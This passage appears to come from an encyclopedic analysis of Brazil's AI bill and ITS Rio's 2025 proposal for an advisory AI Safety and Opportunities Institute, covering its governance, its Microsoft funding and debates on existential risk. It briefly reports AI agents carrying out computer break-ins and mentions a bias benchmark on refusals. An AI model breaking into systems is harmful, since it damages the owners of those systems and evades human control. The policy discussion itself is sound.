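Data Privacy Brasil supported the Senate's final text shortly before the vote. Its *Nota pública sobre votação do projeto de lei de Inteligência Artificial* (2024) praised the risk-based approach but regretted the loss of protections for workers. It accused powerful industries of trying to weaken the bill, including by exempting several stages of development and prototyping from impact assessment. It did not mention ITS Rio. In 2025 Data Privacy Brasil asked the Chamber to add a right to object to the use of personal data for training AI at every level of risk, whereas ITS Rio had wanted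 fewer duties on lower-risk systems.

### What the Senate adopted

The Senate rejected ITS Rio's main request but approved a bill that resembles some of the others:

| ITS Rio's request | Text the Senate approved |
|---|---|
| Abandon risk levels set in advance | Keeps them and lists high-risk uses in Article 14 |
| Grade risk by sector, using evidence | Sets general criteria in Article 15; sector authorities work out the details under Article 16 |
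| Reduce duties on lower-risk uses | Keeps some rights at every level of risk, but treats a preliminary risk assessment as good practice |
| Support small firms and startups | Allows more flexible treatment, but depends on later regulation |
| Give more attention to jobs | Includes provisions on work and training |

The wider research exemption had apparently not been accepted by late November 2024, since Data Privacy Brasil still described similar changes then as attempts to alter the rapporteur's text.

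ITS Rio cannot easily be credited with the changes that match its requests. Almeida and the software industry association Abes had already argued for a large role for sector regulators at the 2022 hearing, and in 2023 Azevedo and colleagues had discussed a clause on different conditions for small firms. The help for startups may also make little difference in practice. Jonathan Goudinho of IBM told the Chamber that the provisions were generic and left companies in a grey area until regulators acted.

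Steibel spoke in the Chamber on 6 August 2025, at a hearing on who should govern AI. *Audiências Públicas da Comissão Especial de Inteligência Artificial da Câmara dos Deputados* (Rodrigues, Novoa and Mendonça, 2025) lists him as the only civil society speaker, alongside four from government and two from business. It does not attribute arguments to individual speakers, so it does not show whether he still wanted to abandon fixed risk levels. It does report that the definition of AI and the grading of risk, the subjects of his 2022 testimony, were still in dispute. Dated statements by him from 2026 about the bill are hard to find.

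## The 2025 proposal for a Brazilian AI institute, and international forums

While the Chamber was holding hearings on the AI bill, ITS Rio was designing an AI Safety and Opportunities Institute (AISO). The institute would study the risks of AI, advise government and industry, and help Brazil benefit from the technology, but it would not regulate. ITS Rio published the proposal, *An AI Safety and Opportunities Institute for Brazil*, on 18 September 2025. The think tank CEBRI, the Brazilian Center for International Relations, supported the work, and Microsoft paid part of the cost.

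Steibel may have shaped the proposal as director, but the report credits only the two organisations. Celina Bottino, ITS Rio's projects director, presented the proposal to researchers abroad a day later in *Announcing the AI Safety and Opportunities Institute for Brazil*. CEBRI's notice of a closed workshop on the idea in Brasília that March, *Artificial Intelligence Safety & Opportunities Institute (AISO) in Brazil*, lists no speakers, so it is unclear whether Steibel spoke there. He was not on the programme of CEBRI's August seminar on similar questions, *AI Governance Pathways* (2025), where Google and Microsoft each had a speaker.

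### The first safety institutes

AI safety institutes are public bodies that study and test advanced AI, usually without power over the companies that build it. The United Kingdom set up the first at its AI summit in November 2023. ITS Rio and CEBRI counted eight by the Paris summit of February 2025, including the European Union's AI Office.

Their main criticism was that governments run these institutes and can quickly change their purpose. The American institute was under review after the repeal of President Biden's order on AI risks, and the British one had replaced "Safety" with "Security" in its name. The American case is the stronger evidence, because the US government renamed its institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June 2025, while ITS Rio accepted that the British change left most of the mandate intact.

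ITS Rio also thought the institutes focused too much on safety and too little on questions such as fairness and competitiveness, and risked repeating the work of standards bodies. They needed to work closely with AI companies, which know far more about their own products than outside testers do.

This description fits some of the eight better than others. The EU's AI Office helps enforce the AI Act, so it is a regulator as well as a research body. South Korea's institute is a consortium of companies, universities and research organisations under government supervision.

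### Features and functions

The AISO would have six features:

- **Independent governance.** Several sectors would run it together.
- **Expert leadership.** Members of its governing body would need knowledge of AI as well as a constituency to represent.
- **An advisory role.** It could not issue rules or penalties.
- **Shared methods.** It would adapt existing tests and standards, because new ones are expensive to develop.
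- **Cooperation.** It would be a "hub of hubs", connecting Brazilian bodies with one another and with institutes abroad.
- **The common good.** It would work only for public benefit.

The last feature is too vague to guide decisions, since people can claim a public benefit for almost any AI project. The others are more useful, especially the plan to reuse methods, which would let a small institute start work sooner.

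The proposed institute would research AI, including ways to assess both its dangers and its uses. It would turn the results into guidelines and test protocols that companies and public bodies could follow. It would also bring together organisations that now work separately.

ITS Rio wanted the AISO to be an adviser because Brazil already had, or was about to have, enough regulators. They included the data protection authority, the supervisory system in the Senate's bill, and Inmetro, the national metrology institute, which sets technical requirements for products and checks that they meet them. The AISO would give these bodies expertise they could not easily build alone.

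The plan's weakness is that an advisory institute cannot make a company hand over a model for testing. In September 2026, authorities in seven Latin American countries, including Brazil, reported difficulty getting access to Anthropic's Mythos, a model with strong cyberattack abilities, according to Folha's *Brasil fica de fora de projetos avançados de OpenAI e Anthropic* (2026). The institute would probably have the same difficulty. ITS Rio did not explain how the AISO would obtain access. One answer would be for a regulator to demand it on the institute's behalf.

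### Who would run it

ITS Rio proposed two forms of governance and left the choice open. The first was an independent centre run by experts from different sectors, so that no group could take it over without support from the others. ITS Rio admitted that officials would find it hard to take part formally. The second was a state body in which outsiders would share in the work, as well as receiving information and answering consultations. ITS Rio admitted that this body would find it hard to raise money from outside the state.

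The model for shared control was Brazil's Internet Steering Committee, CGI.br, on which government, business, academics and civil society have seats. ITS Rio acknowledged that such bodies respond more slowly and tend to be conservative. That is a serious drawback for an institute that would have to keep up with new AI models.

An independent centre would be safer from a change of government, but its advice would be easier to ignore. A state body would be closer to the regulators, but exposed to the same political changes that had disrupted the American institute. Steibel had also documented in his open government reviews that civil society groups abandoned Brazil's second action plan because they thought officials had chosen its commitments alone. A state-run AISO would therefore need written rules on what its outside members could decide.

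### The two consultations

ITS Rio first discussed the design in Paris in February 2025 with more than 40 peers from the Network of Centers, a global group of internet research centres. A month later it consulted more than 25 people in Brazil, about two thirds of them from government and the rest from business and academia. Both meetings used the Chatham House Rule, which lets participants report what people said but not who said it, so outsiders cannot tell which requests came from officials and which from companies.

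That breakdown of the Brazilian meeting lists no civil society groups, which is odd for a proposal that depends on shared governance. ITS Rio is a civil society group, but it was hosting the discussion.

According to the summary that ITS Rio published with CEBRI, participants wanted the institute to limit itself to safety and risk, specifically "red lines", or uses of AI that should be off limits. The examples were mass surveillance and social scoring, which UNESCO's 2021 recommendation on AI ethics opposes. This focus fits poorly with the "opportunities" in the institute's name, and ITS Rio did not say how it would reconcile the two.

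Participants suggested public, private or mixed funding. They also worried about overlap with Inmetro and with a National Center for Algorithmic Transparency and Trustworthy AI that the federal government had promised in its Brazilian AI Plan. Some wanted to build on Inmetro instead of creating a new institute. Inmetro already has a network of accredited laboratories, and it has set up its own centre to apply AI to measurement and technical regulation, as Jornal do Sudoeste's *Inmetro cria seu próprio centro de inteligência artificial aplicada* reported.

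Using Inmetro would save time and money. But Inmetro writes binding technical rules, and its inspection network can start proceedings against firms that break them. An AISO inside Inmetro would be part of a state regulator, which ITS Rio wanted to avoid.

### Safety and opportunities

ITS Rio's best argument for the second half of the name was that innovation policy needs better tools. Safety researchers have benchmarks, stress tests and teams that try to make a model misbehave, while governments that want to promote innovation mostly hand out money or relax rules, for example through sandboxes. An institute could develop better ways to find out which uses of AI work.

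The two aims sometimes call for the same work. *Latin America in search of its stake in AI safety*, a 2026 survey by a Brazilian researcher, describes MiJaBench, a test in English and Portuguese from the Federal University of Goiás. The test showed that a model's likelihood of refusing a harmful request could change sharply depending on which minority group the request targeted. Safety researchers need this information, and so do hospitals and schools choosing a chatbot.

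They would still compete for staff and money. ITS Rio warned that AI experts were scarce, and it gave no budget for the AISO. Its comparison of foreign institutes, based on figures from October 2024, lists about $7.5 million a year for Singapore's and more than $65 million for Britain's. If Brazil matched Singapore and split the money evenly, safety would get less than $4 million a year.

Promoting AI's opportunities is also much better funded. The Brazilian AI Plan provides for R$23 billion of investment between 2024 and 2028. In August 2026 the government announced R$2.2 billion for infrastructure, including about R$1 billion for a supercomputer, according to Lusa's *Brazil* (2026). Brazil has not neglected the promotion of AI, so the AISO should probably reserve most of its budget for testing and study opportunities only where the same tests serve both purposes.

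### Microsoft's money

Microsoft's funding creates a conflict of interest, because the company sells AI systems that the institute might assess. Microsoft is also a member of CEBRI, as are Google, Amazon Web Services and Huawei. The report discloses the funding but not the amount.

There is no evidence that Microsoft influenced the conclusions. Most of the existing institutes were already advisory, and ITS Rio had argued for lighter and more flexible AI rules in 2024. Still, large AI companies have an interest in a body that cannot compel them to do anything, and the report would be more convincing on this point if someone else had paid for it.

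The bigger omission is that ITS Rio reported private funding as an option for the AISO without proposing any safeguards, even though it had warned that one group could capture the institute. It could have proposed its own 20% cap on any one funder's share. A safety institute would also need a rule to keep companies from paying for tests of their own products.

### Existential risk

Existential risk in this debate means the possibility of AI causing human extinction or a permanent loss of human control. ITS Rio linked the change of mood in Paris to "growing concern that the existential threats of AI overestimate the risks". It attributed this view to others but used it to justify the turn towards opportunities. ITS Rio also argued that AI posed less of a threat than nuclear weapons and was "not a weapon in itself". It feared that treating AI as a security problem would crowd out debate about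 development.

Later evidence has made that position harder to defend. According to the encyclopedia article *AI Security Institute*, the British institute had found by December 2025 that AI was helping non-experts succeed at laboratory work they could not do before. In September 2026 Folha reported a series of break-ins by AI agents.

This evidence does not measure the chance of extinction. But AI agents that break into computer systems do what an attacker does, so it is not very reassuring that AI isn't designed as a weapon. ITS Rio wrote before this evidence appeared. An institute designed today would need to treat cyberattacks as a central risk, whatever its founders thought about extinction.

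Brazilian debate has moved only a little in that direction. Officials and experts discuss existential risk and loss of control but still focus on disinformation, discrimination and jobs, according to GDA's *Brasil foca mais em risco imediato do que no 'existencial'*, a September 2026 O Globo article. The Latin American survey argues that the two sets of worries overlap, because people could gradually lose influence as AI takes over more of the economy and the state, which resembles the region's older fear of depending on foreign technology.

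It is hard to find any dated statement by Steibel himself on existential risk.

### What Brazil has done since

Brazil has not created the AISO. The 2026 survey described it as a proposal without a legal mandate or a budget, and found that no Latin American government was running an AI safety institute. The survey also repeated a second-hand report that Brazil had announced a safety institute for environmental uses of AI at the Paris summit. The AISO report, published seven months after the summit, says that Brazil had no such institute and does not mention the announcement. It is also unclear what happened to the promised transparency centre.

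Regulators could take on some of the AISO's work. The government's December 2025 bill on the supervisory system would allow support for AI safety evaluation and for research into environmental certification, according to the text in IAB's *Indicacao no 121 2025 Mensagem 1.845 da Presidencia da Republica* (2026). The bill also provides for guidelines on AI's effects on workers. This would let the research start without a new institution, but it would put research and regulation in the same system.

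Another AI bill, PL 2668/2025, would create more demand for technical advice. It would require independent bodies or specialised internal teams to audit high-risk systems regularly, under criteria set by the data protection authority. Auditors would need reliable tests, which the AISO could help choose. A Chamber committee approved the bill in August 2026, but GDA reported that three more committees had to consider it before a floor vote.

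Participants in ITS Rio's consultations wanted Brazil to work with the international network of safety institutes. By the 2026 survey, no Latin American country had joined the network, even as an observer. *Brazil Joins China-Led AI Body WAICO as US Stays Out* (Silva, 2026) reports that Brazil did become a founding member of WAICO, a China-led AI organisation that the United States has not joined. Membership may give Brazil more diplomatic options, but it does not replace access to the American models that Brazilian authorities want to examine.

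### Steibel's own arguments, in Brazil and abroad

The best evidence of Steibel's own thinking in 2025 is his slides for the Chamber's hearing on 6 August, six weeks before the AISO report. In the slides, titled *O dilema dos Guarda-chuvas* ("the umbrella dilemma"), Steibel (2025) did not mention the institute. He warned about fragmented regulation, market concentration, and the reach of the authority that would cover sectors without a regulator. He wanted sector regulators to prevail in their own fields.

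He also proposed exempting low-risk AI, AI whose limited risks other rules already covered, and AI that had only just come out of a university or started in a startup. These amendments would have kept the bill's risk levels, which ITS Rio had asked the Senate a year earlier to abandon. The exemption for new startups goes too far, because a new company's hiring or medical tool can do as much harm as an old company's.

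The slides help explain why an institute for users of AI might appeal to him. His table of revenues at large Brazilian companies shows IT and telecoms with about 4% of the total, far behind retail, farming and electricity. He seems to have meant that AI rules would mostly affect firms outside the technology industry. Giving sector regulators more power would also increase the need for shared test methods, which the AISO was supposed to provide.

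Steibel's international record shows many more roles he has held than arguments he has made. It is hard to find dated statements by him on AI at the World Economic Forum, the Organization of American States or the 2024 e-Governance Conference in Tallinn, or evidence that he had a role in AI talks at the G20, BRICS or the United Nations. The Network of Centers meeting in Paris discussed ITS Rio's proposal, but under the Chatham House Rule no particular comments can be attributed to him. His international work has also covered encryption, the subject of a 2019 paper for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank in Washington.
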